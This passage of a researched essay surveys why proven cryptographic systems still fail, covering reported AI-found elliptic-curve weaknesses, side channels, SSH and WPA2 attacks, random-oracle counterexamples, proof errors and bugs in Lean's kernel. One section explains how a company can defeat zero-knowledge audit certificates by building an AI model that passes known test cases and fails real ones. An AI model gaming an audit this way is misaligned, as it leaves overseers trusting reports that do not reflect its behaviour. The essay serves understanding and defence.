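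Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had independently confirmed part of this. He told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms in current use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He also saw no immediate threat.

Everything more specific comes from unnamed sources. On December 7 *The New York Times* reported that the discoveries amounted to "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated the finding in November. Some of the newspaper's sources said the attack was more than theoretical and didn't need a quantum computer.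 One thought it affected only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper couldn't determine how severe the weakness was. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, treats the report, if it holds up, as evidence of a more immediate danger than the lattice papers present.

Elliptic curves of around 256 bits are therefore the most likely to be broken. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of reports, because Valsorda and Google both relied on the NSA's guidance. The newspaper's sources add new evidence, but they disagree about how far the problem extends. Nobody has said publicly how many steps the attack takes. If it takes 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, it is a remarkable discovery but nobody can use it. If it takes 2^70, a government could read old messages it has stored.

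### What decades of failed attacks are worth

How strongly failed attacks support a hardness assumption depends on who made them. If the attackers all used the same method, a different one may still succeed.

A small calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that before anyone studies a system, there is a 50% chance that it has a serious weakness. If it has one, human researchers will find it within forty years with probability h. After forty years without a break, the chance that there is a weakness is

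(1 − h) / (2 − h)

If a hardness assumption starts with a 50% chance of having a weakness, and researchers had a 90% chance of finding any weakness within forty years, their failure to find one lowers the probability that it exists to about 9%. If they had only a 50% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 33%. Forty years of failure are therefore strong evidence for the assumption only if human researchers would probably have found a weakness that was there. SIKE gives reason to doubt that they would, because the theorem needed to break it was older than the system. The forty years are also hard to count as forty separate tests, because the researchers learned from the same textbooks and tried similar ideas.

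Now suppose a new attacker can find any weakness that exists. The old record still counts, since past attacks have removed the weaknesses that people can easily find, but the chance that the system falls is now the full 9% or 33%. If ten such systems each have an independent 9% chance of a weakness, the chance that all ten survive is about 39%. At 33% each, it is less than 2%.

This is a reason to agree with Aaronson (2026), who wrote in *Every call* on November 27 that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived the "newly superhuman AI mathematicians without a scratch". He had no specific information about a dangerous break. Agreeing with him doesn't require distrusting any particular system, because each can be fairly likely to survive even if it is unlikely that all of them will. Real systems share some of their mathematics, which makes their chances of surviving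 less independent but also means one discovery can break several at once.

Quantum computers were an earlier example of a new kind of attacker. In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and break elliptic-curve cryptography. Almost everyone who had tried to factor large numbers until then had assumed an ordinary computer, so their failures were no evidence against Shor's method. But a large enough quantum computer was decades away, so cryptographers had time to design replacements. If the newspaper's sources are right, exploiting the new weaknesses the labs found requires only existing computers.

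Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) is more optimistic. She denies that the foundations are crumbling and welcomes AI as a way to test old assumptions and develop stronger ones. She thinks confidence should come from systems' ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new findings, and that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, a technique that usually relies on structured lattices. She therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but her account of the lattice results agrees with CIRG's.

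Her argument works best if the people doing the scrutiny publish what they find, and they don't always. By 1974, researchers at IBM had discovered a powerful way of analysing ciphers while designing the US encryption standard DES. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics had to rediscover it years later. Until then, outsiders could easily have taken the lack of published attacks of this kind on other ciphers as evidence that those ciphers were strong. Elliptic curves may have been in the same position this autumn, if Anthropic found the weakness in October.

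Eli Ben-Sasson also sees no reason to panic and wants the world to rely on several kinds of mathematics. He favours hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint, because they are less patterned than lattices and AI is very good at spotting patterns. He runs StarkWare, whose main technology uses hash functions. The lattice results partly support him, since the attack exploited the pattern in the blocks. A better argument for hash-based signatures is that they need little more than a one-way function, which every signature scheme needs anyway.

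But hash functions can't replace ML-KEM, because nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from them alone. Some have also failed. SHA-1, published in 1995, was supposed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint, but researchers found such a pair in 2017 with about 2^63 steps, instead of the 2^80 its designers had intended. Not every use of SHA-1 failed, because nobody has published a practical way to run it backwards.

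The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Judging by age alone, his surprise is reasonable, since elliptic curves had 41 years of scrutiny and the design behind ML-KEM dates from 2017. But the labs' models, which found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, also attacked the lattice standards and found no practical break. For anyone worried about AI attackers, that may be more informative than several more decades of human effort.

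How much a failed attack tells us depends on how hard the models tried, which the labs haven't fully disclosed. CIRG asked them to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a failed attack took an afternoon or months of searching by thousands of AI agents. Evidence that a system resisted attack would also go out of date quickly. Human cryptographers in 2020 were not much cleverer than those in 1990, so people's earlier failures remained relevant to their later attempts. But an AI model's failure in November 2026 is much weaker evidence about its successor a year later, so the labs would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

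## Correct proofs, broken systems: what the model left out

An attacker can defeat a system by doing something that its adversary model leaves out, as the researchers who took control of quantum detectors did. The attacker does not need to refute the hardness assumption or find a mistake in the proof. The theorem remains true after such an attack, so rechecking the proof cannot reveal the problem.

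### A channel missing from the model

The smart cards that leaked their keys through their use of electricity had a side channel, meaning that their physical behaviour gave away information. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to decrypt or sign can reveal the secret key, for RSA and several other systems. In 1999 he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published the attack that uses electricity. The security proofs had not covered computing time or electricity use.

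A small leak can greatly reduce the work an attacker has to do. A fast machine would need thousands of years to try every combination on the lock with twenty dials. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief who can hear the clicks needs at most 200 tries, ten for each dial.

In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's private key over a local network by timing its replies. These attacks had at first seemed to require equipment close to the device.

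Researchers responded by adding leaks to their models. A popular approach, which Barthe describes, is the constant-time policy. It assumes that the attacker sees which path a program takes at each branch and which memory addresses it uses. In some versions, the attacker also learns something about the numbers used in arithmetic operations whose speed varies. A program satisfies the policy if none of this information depends on the secret. The program can still leak the secret in ways the policy doesn't cover, such as through the electricity it uses.

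### An ability missing from the model

Administrators use the SSH (Secure Shell) protocol to log in to distant computers. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that its encryption was insecure and proposed several small changes. They proved that the modified versions protect both secrecy and integrity, even if the attacker can submit ciphertexts for decryption. In a draft standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told programmers that, with the recommended changes, an application's encryption "will provably resist" a list of attacks. The final version, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes*, was published in January 2006.

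*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described attacks on OpenSSH, which together with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH software at the time. One attack recovered 32 bits of an encrypted message with a probability of 2^-18, or about 1 in 262,000. Another recovered 14 bits with a probability of 2^-14, the same as a blind guess, but the attacker could tell when the answer was right.

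The leaks were small, and each attempt ended the connection, so an attacker would have needed a great many connections carrying the same secret, such as a password. In tests on an unmodified server, the 14-bit attack succeeded several times, but the 32-bit attack never succeeded in the time available.

OpenSSH was using the original encryption, which Bellare and colleagues had already called insecure. But Albrecht and colleagues showed that one of the versions with a proof would be at least as vulnerable if somebody added it to OpenSSH in the natural way. The model differed from the software in three respects:

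- In the model, the server receives a whole packet of data and then decrypts it. A real server receives data in pieces, and an attacker can choose when to send each piece.
- A real packet starts with an encrypted number that gives its length. The server has to decrypt this number first, to know how much data to wait for. The model had no length field.
- In the model, every error produces the same message. OpenSSH reacted differently to different errors.

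An attacker could therefore watch a real server react to decrypted data before the server had checked that the packet was genuine. In *Security proofs prove non-failproof* (2017), the cryptographer Jon Callas compares this to an unpickable lock in a glass door, where somebody looking through the glass can see enough to have the right key made.

Three other versions with proofs, including the one that became a standard, resisted the attacks. All four had proofs in the same model, so engineers could not tell from the proofs which one was weak.

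In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) proved the standardised version secure in a model that includes the length field and data arriving in pieces. They wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. The earlier theorem remained true, but it no longer supported the promise made to programmers.

Others later generalised this model. In 2016 Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues corrected and extended the general version in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, then used it to prove the security of three newer kinds of SSH encryption. They worked from detailed descriptions of what the OpenSSH code does, partly because one of the three had no full specification. They also scanned the internet and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. Another 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a smaller program, were vulnerable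 to a variant.

### Theorems used outside their conditions

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi networks. A device and a router first agree on a fresh key through a handshake. They then encrypt their data with this key and a counter that goes up by one with each packet.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake correct for various settings and ways of recovering from errors. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that a device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key.

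In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the KRACK attack. An attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counter to zero. The device then encrypted new packets the same way as old ones, like the Soviet cables that shared a one-time pad page, so the attacker could often read what the device sent. Some Android phones switched to a key of all zeros, which exposed everything they sent.

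The handshake proof concerned who could learn the key, and KRACK never revealed it. The encryption proof assumed a condition that the handshake didn't guarantee. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that people had studied both parts but apparently "nobody looked closely at the two components as they were connected together". He partly blames the standards body, the IEEE, for making its specifications hard for outsiders to obtain. He also thinks that analyzing the parts together is difficult because the number of cases to consider grows exponentially.

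*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The Wi-Fi standard is over three thousand pages long, and the model covers both parts of WPA2 along with features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. Attackers in the model can exploit a repeated counter value, and without countermeasures the model reproduces the KRACK attacks. This test matters because a model in which a known attack is impossible can't show that a patch prevents it. The paper then proves that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret.

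Ordinary computer arithmetic violated the conditions of another theorem, about differential privacy, which is a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about anyone in it. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a disease, and the number is 100 without Alice and 101 with her. The hospital adds random noise to the number before publishing, so an attacker who sees the result should learn almost nothing about whether Alice has the disease.

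The definition, which Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2006, compares two databases that differ in one person's data. For every set of possible results,

probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

where a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard method uses noise x with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). If the published result is y, the noise was y − 100 without Alice and y − 101 with her. The sizes of these two numbers differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

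With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105. If an attacker thought there was a 50% chance that Alice had the disease, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, and this limit is unconditional.

But the proof is about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, rounded to about 16 significant digits. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that rounding leaves gaps among the possible results, and that the gaps depend on the true number. In an invented example with fewer digits, if the true number is 100, the computer might be able to produce 103.41 and 103.43 but never 103.42. If the true number is 101, it might be able to produce 103.42. Anyone who sees 103.42 then knows for certain that Alice has the disease, although the theorem seemed to limit their confidence to 52.5%.

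Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable, and that an attacker could defeat the protection with a few queries. He proposed a repair that rounds the noisy result to a coarser grid, and proved that it gives a slightly weaker guarantee on real floating-point hardware.

### A definition that asks for too little

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* examines whether Wi-Fi attacks violate the properties that the standard requires, or whether those properties are too weak. The KRACK attack didn't violate the properties that had been proved for the handshake. The key stayed secret, and nobody could impersonate the device or the router. The requirements were too weak because they didn't include installing each key only once.

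A recent example is auditing AI. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy, but the company doesn't want to reveal how it works. Cryptographers have designed certificates for this situation. The company first makes a commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing the model in an envelope, so that it can't switch to another one later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the model in the envelope scored, say, 99% on a set of test cases, without revealing anything else about it.

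Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that such a proof covers only those test cases, whereas the auditor cares about future customers. If the company knows the test cases in advance, it can prepare an AI model that does well on them and badly on everything else, even though every step of the cryptography works as its designers proved.

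To find out how much this matters, they built such AI models for six public datasets. They set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data, used 500 or 1,000 other cases for the audit, and averaged the results over ten runs. In one attack, a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit got less than 30% of the fresh cases right, which is worse than random guessing. They also tested fairness, measured as the difference between the rates at which men and women receive a favourable decision. The gap was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on fresh data, where the decision depended almost entirely on the person's sex. Standard statistical tests didn't detect the manipulation. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of AI model, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

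Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification methods. Three were vulnerable, and another three would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as their designers had suggested. Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier work isn't technically wrong.

Its proposed definition requires the AI model to perform well on the whole population the test cases come from, up to a small error. The company therefore has to seal its envelope before the auditor draws the cases at random. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 cases and passes any model that gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, and one that meets the 5% target has less than a 0.1% chance of failing.

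The auditor needs new cases for each audit, since a company that has seen the old ones could prepare for them. The guarantee also doesn't cover a change in the population, such as a new kind of customer. The method doesn't fix certificates stating that an AI model was trained with differential privacy, because the company still chooses the training data.

### Proofs with an imaginary hash function

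Some models are unrealistic on purpose. Many systems use a hash function, and their proofs would be easier if its outputs were completely random. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed writing such proofs with the hash function replaced by an imaginary box called a random oracle. Everyone, including the attacker, can send it inputs. It returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Designers prove that a system is secure with the box and then build it with a real hash function.

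A random oracle makes proofs easier because an attacker knows nothing about its answer to a question that nobody has asked. A reduction also has access to every question the attacker asks. The usual proofs for the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on random oracles.

No real hash function is a random oracle, because a real one is a short program that anybody can read. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi used this difference to construct a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. In outline, it works like this:

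1. Take any secure signature scheme and add a strange rule. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program and runs it with the program's own text as input.
2. The signer also looks up the hash of that text. If the program's output is the same as the hash, the signer reveals the secret key.
3. With a random oracle that gives 256-bit answers, any given program has a 2^-256 chance of matching. The rule almost never applies, so the scheme is secure.
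4. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the program that computes the function. Its output always matches, so the signer gives away the key.

The three authors disagreed so much about what this meant for practice that they wrote separate conclusions.

Defenders of random oracles usually argue that nobody would build such a scheme, and that no natural scheme has failed for this reason. Koblitz and Menezes, who are sceptical of much else in this field, defended random oracles in 2015, arguing that there was no evidence that a proof's need for one indicates a real weakness, and that attempts to avoid them had sometimes produced weaker protocols.

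Taken literally, the defence was already false. A natural way to authenticate a message is to put a shared secret key in front of it and use the hash of the two as a tag. This is secure with a random oracle, because a forger who doesn't know the key can't ask the oracle for the hash of the key followed by a new message. But with several popular hash functions, including SHA-256, anyone who sees a tag can make a valid one for a longer message. In 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo found that the photo site Flickr used this design with an older hash function, which let outsiders forge requests. Defenders can fairly reply that cryptographers had known about the problem for years and that Flickr wasn't relying on a proof. Newer functions such as SHA-3 don't have this weakness. Still, the example shows that a random-oracle proof is useful only if the real hash function has no structure that an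 attacker can exploit.

A result from 2025 is harder to dismiss. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks the prover random questions, and a dishonest prover gets caught because it can't predict them. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced the questions with hashes of the conversation so far, so that the prover can write the whole proof alone. If the hash function is a random oracle, a dishonest prover still can't predict the questions. But Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that for a proof system of a kind people use in practice, a prover could get a false statement accepted whichever real hash function replaced the oracle. Green's *How to prove false statements part 2* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) describes their result as a case where a scheme appears secure in one setting but might not actually be secure.

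The attack requires the prover to choose an unusual computation and make false statements about it. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Schneier calls such situations "highly contrived" and doesn't expect real attacks to follow, though he accepts that the result rules out a general proof that the method is safe. He is probably right about ordinary signatures, where nobody gets to choose a computation. But his objection is weaker than it would have been in 1998, when the scheme itself was absurd. The 2025 attack is on a realistic scheme, and only the computation is contrived. Some blockchains let strangers supply the computations, so their designers can't assume that none will be contrived.

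### Whether better models are enough

Supporters of security proofs can reply that these failures led to better models, as they did for SSH, WPA2, side channels, differential privacy and the AI certificates. A better model rules out the known attack and any other attack that uses the same abilities. The original theorems also held within the limits of their models.

But several of the repaired systems failed again. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens got around the first countermeasures to KRACK, including their own. Nobody had proved those countermeasures sufficient. They concluded that "preventing key reinstallations is harder than expected" and called for formal models of the protocol. OpenSSH's first defence against the 2009 attack had no proof either, and the 2016 study found a way around it using timing.

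Even systems with proofs in a better model have failed. In 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk published an attack called Terrapin, which let somebody between two computers delete messages from the start of an SSH connection without either side noticing. It affected ChaCha20-Poly1305, one of the encryption methods that researchers had proved secure in 2016. That proof covered the encrypted part of a connection, but the attack began in the handshake before it. As with KRACK, the weakness was in how the two parts were combined.

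The same thing happened with side channels. In 2022 researchers used an attack called Hertzbleed to recover keys from constant-time versions of SIKE, a few weeks before a mathematical attack broke SIKE itself. Hertzbleed worked because modern processors change speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data. The program could therefore take different amounts of time for different keys, even though it followed the same steps. In differential privacy, some designers avoided floating-point numbers by generating noise from whole numbers. Jiankai Jin and colleagues then found that the time this took could reveal how much noise the computer had added.

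Better models also arrive late. The KRACK attack appeared twelve years after the proof of the WPA2 handshake, and it took another three years for anyone to have a model that could detect it. Throughout those years, people used Wi-Fi devices that the proofs seemed to cover.

Engineers could have found some of these omissions earlier. The theorem about WPA2's encryption explicitly required that counter values never repeat, so someone could have asked which part of the protocol guaranteed this. One reader replied to Green that combining the two proofs would have been easy if the standards body had demanded it. Cremers and colleagues faced three thousand pages, which suggests that a full proof would have been hard, but checking one stated condition is a much smaller task. An auditor can likewise read a certificate's definition and see that it mentions only the test cases. Missing side channels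 are harder to find in advance because a theorem doesn't list physical effects its author didn't think of.

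## When the proof is wrong, and what machine checking adds

The theorems behind SSH and WPA2 were true, but they didn't cover everything attackers could do. Cryptographers have also published proofs with mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for more than a decade.

### Mistakes that reviewers missed

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, which uses two hash functions to mix a message with random bits before RSA or a similar function encrypts it. OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed it had a proof, in the random oracle model, of security against attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted. Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* that nobody had published a complete proof. He circulated this result in 2000 and published it in 2001, so the mistake lasted about six years.

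The gap was in the reduction, which has to answer the attacker's decryption requests without knowing the secret key. Bellare and Rogaway argued that an attacker can't make a valid ciphertext without first making certain queries to the random oracles, and that the reduction can use those queries to work out the message. The argument holds until the attacker receives the ciphertext it is trying to break. Whoever made that ciphertext also queried the oracles, and an attacker who alters it might benefit from the answers without making any queries. The original argument therefore covers only attackers who make all their decryption requests before they see that ciphertext.

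Shoup also proved that no reduction of the usual kind could fill this gap for every function that designers might combine with OAEP. RSA is an exception. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000) proved in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* that the standard resists these attacks, because recovering a large part of RSA's input is as hard as recovering all of it. Shoup remarks that this is true "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The repaired theorem is also very loose. According to Shoup, even his own reduction for a modified scheme gave no meaningful guarantee for 1,024-bit keys, a common size at the time, and the repair for RSA is looser still.

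OCB2 was broken after researchers found an error in its security proof. Rogaway designed it in 2004 to encrypt messages and detect tampering, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu were going through the proof for educational purposes when they noticed what looked like a small gap. They believed in the design and tried to repair the proof, but found an attack instead. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge messages after obtaining a single encryption. Within three weeks, two other researchers had extended the attack to let an active attacker decrypt entire messages.

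The mistake had lasted 14 years. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper that combined the attacks, traces it to a component that is secure only if the surrounding design follows certain rules, which OCB2 sometimes broke. WPA2 had a similar problem with its counter, but there the two parts had separate proofs by different people, while the OCB2 oversight was inside one proof. ISO withdrew OCB2 in 2019. The attacks don't work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after it.

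GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, also had a mistake in its original proof. Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Kazuhiko Minematsu found it in 2012, eight years after the design appeared. They repaired the proof, although the new bound was weaker. A mistake in a proof doesn't show that a system is insecure, but until OCB2 was broken in 2018, its users had the same kind of evidence for its security as GCM's users had.

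### What a proof assistant checks

Barthe calls proofs by reduction "complex and error-prone". A proof assistant is a program that does the most tedious part of checking them. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks every step. Well-known examples are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

A proof assistant would have caught the mistake in OCB2. The theorem about the component would have included the rules as conditions, and the kernel would have rejected the proof until someone showed that OCB2 always follows them. A proof assistant would not have caught the problems with SSH, because the SSH proofs were correct.

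In 2011, *Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP* presented a machine-checked proof of OAEP's security and corrected minor errors that had remained in published proofs after some fifteen years of scrutiny. Barthe describes later work that extended a security proof for RSA-OAEP from the mathematical design to a program in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor runs.

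Even a machine-checked proof depends on a trusted base, which the check itself doesn't verify. This includes the axioms, the kernel (the program that checks the proof) and the computer that runs the kernel. Somebody also has to read the theorem and its definitions, because the kernel doesn't check whether they express the intended claim.

Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Lean would accept the proof, since the theorem is true. Similarly, if a typo made an adversary model contradictory, no attacker could fit it. A proof that every attacker in the model fails would then be correct but worthless, because it would cover no attackers.

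### An operating system with a proof

seL4 is a kernel in a different sense, the core of an operating system. It keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with each other. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its code, written in the language C, does what its specification describes.

That version had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The whole project took about 25 person-years. The proof had 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, which is about 27 lines for every line of code it covered. But the specification had only 4,900 lines, so anyone who trusts Isabelle has far less to read than the full proof.

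People using the kernel had found 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and the proof then uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure. Changing the design took a lot of work, however. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

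The developers publish a list of what they still take for granted, *seL4's What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they don't change its behaviour |
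| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory to behave normally |
| Other devices | Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel |
| Side channels | Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing (this concerns only the proof of confidentiality) |

The developers also assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider both very likely, and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions in the table instead. Most such proofs also assume that the compiler is correct. On some processors, the developers avoid this assumption by using automatic tools to check the machine code the compiler produces.

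Later defects support this advice. seL4 versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 had a flaw that could break the isolation between programs, but the seL4 project reports that it affected only certain virtual-machine configurations that had no proof. In July 2026 the project announced a release that fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance, an area where the proof relies on assumptions (seL4, 2026). Developers found some of the other problems fixed in that release while extending the proofs to new configurations. They have also audited the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

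### Looking for bugs in software with proofs

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the code being translated. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published an unusually thorough test of it. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs and checks whether they give the same results when compiled by different compilers.

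Researchers using Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested. CompCert had a few, all in parts without a proof or in its description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. The steps with proofs produced none of the wrong translations found in the other compilers, although the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for them.

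In 2017 Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers work together and come with proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

- Eleven were in the code that connects the part with a proof to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the specifications.
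- Two were in the verification tools. In one case, the tools could report that a program had passed after the prover had crashed.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Both studies suggest that proofs are very effective at preventing bugs in the parts of a system they cover, and that testers should concentrate on where that coverage ends.

AI systems now write such proofs too. VERINA, a benchmark from May 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. In one attempt per task, the best model at the time wrote correct code for about 61% of them, an adequate specification for about half, and a valid proof for fewer than 4%. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that by April 2026 AI agents had written the proof for lean-zip, an entire program for compressing and decompressing data. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents could try more than once.

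Kiran Gopinathan then had Claude test lean-zip with unusual inputs, and described the result in *kirancodes.me's Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. According to the findings that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, lean-zip's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. Claude found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One could stop the program from working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that compiled Lean programs depend on. Regehr, posting as regehr (2026), called this very similar to his own experience with CompCert.

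The same question of what a proof covers caused a dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library that includes ML-KEM. In February 2026 its maker, Cryspen, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), already in a bitter argument with Cryspen, replied that it had found three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, and one was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. It is debatable whether a mistake in a specification is a bug in "verified code", but the mistake matters to users either way, because code proven to match a wrong specification is also wrong.

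### When the checker is wrong

A mistake in the kernel of a proof assistant is more serious, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept any statement. In the summer of 2026, people found several such mistakes in Lean.

The most striking case involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with help from AI, that Lean accepted.

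The disproof was false and relied on a missing check in the kernel. Gopinathan reported the bug three days later, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Careful users also run proofs through nanoda, an independently written checker, but a week-old version of nanoda had accepted the disproof too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean (2026) advised anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update both programs.

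Two checkers guard against honest mistakes much better than one. If each wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for a single proof that exploits a bug in each checker. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof got past nanoda so soon after its bug became public, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

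AI is also making such bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug earlier in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lean (2026) acknowledged. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the flaw was outside the kernel, in how Lean handled pieces of text, and that the company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found bugs of this kind in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

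Lean's developers fixed all of these bugs. After a fix, anyone can check whether old proofs still pass in the new kernel. Journals have no comparable way to recheck every paper that a careless referee approved.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before they could produce many. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result in other work. Mathematicians don't rely on formal derivations from axioms, since "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would give proofs about programs the same scrutiny, because they are long and boring.

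Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, called their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Defenders of verification also answered that a machine can check a dull proof as carefully as an interesting one.

The defenders were right about checking. Mistakes in OAEP and OCB2 survived the social process for years. Formal proofs also take less human work than they used to. In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that formalising one page of a textbook took about a week, and AI agents now do much of that work. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had a good point about specifications. A proof checker's kernel can check seL4's 3,500 pages of proof in place of human readers, but people still need to read the 4,900 lines of specification.

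The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. Ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the editors. Others replied that nobody in the field claimed to prove anything about physical machines, although a lawsuit soon followed over what the makers of the VIPER chip had claimed.

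Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee how a device will behave, and seL4's developers agree that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". But that is a poor reason to do without proofs, because a cosmic ray that changes a computer's memory can make software fail whether it has a proof or has only passed every test. Engineers have to choose between the two, and the results from CompCert favour proofs.

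### Proofs that nobody has understood

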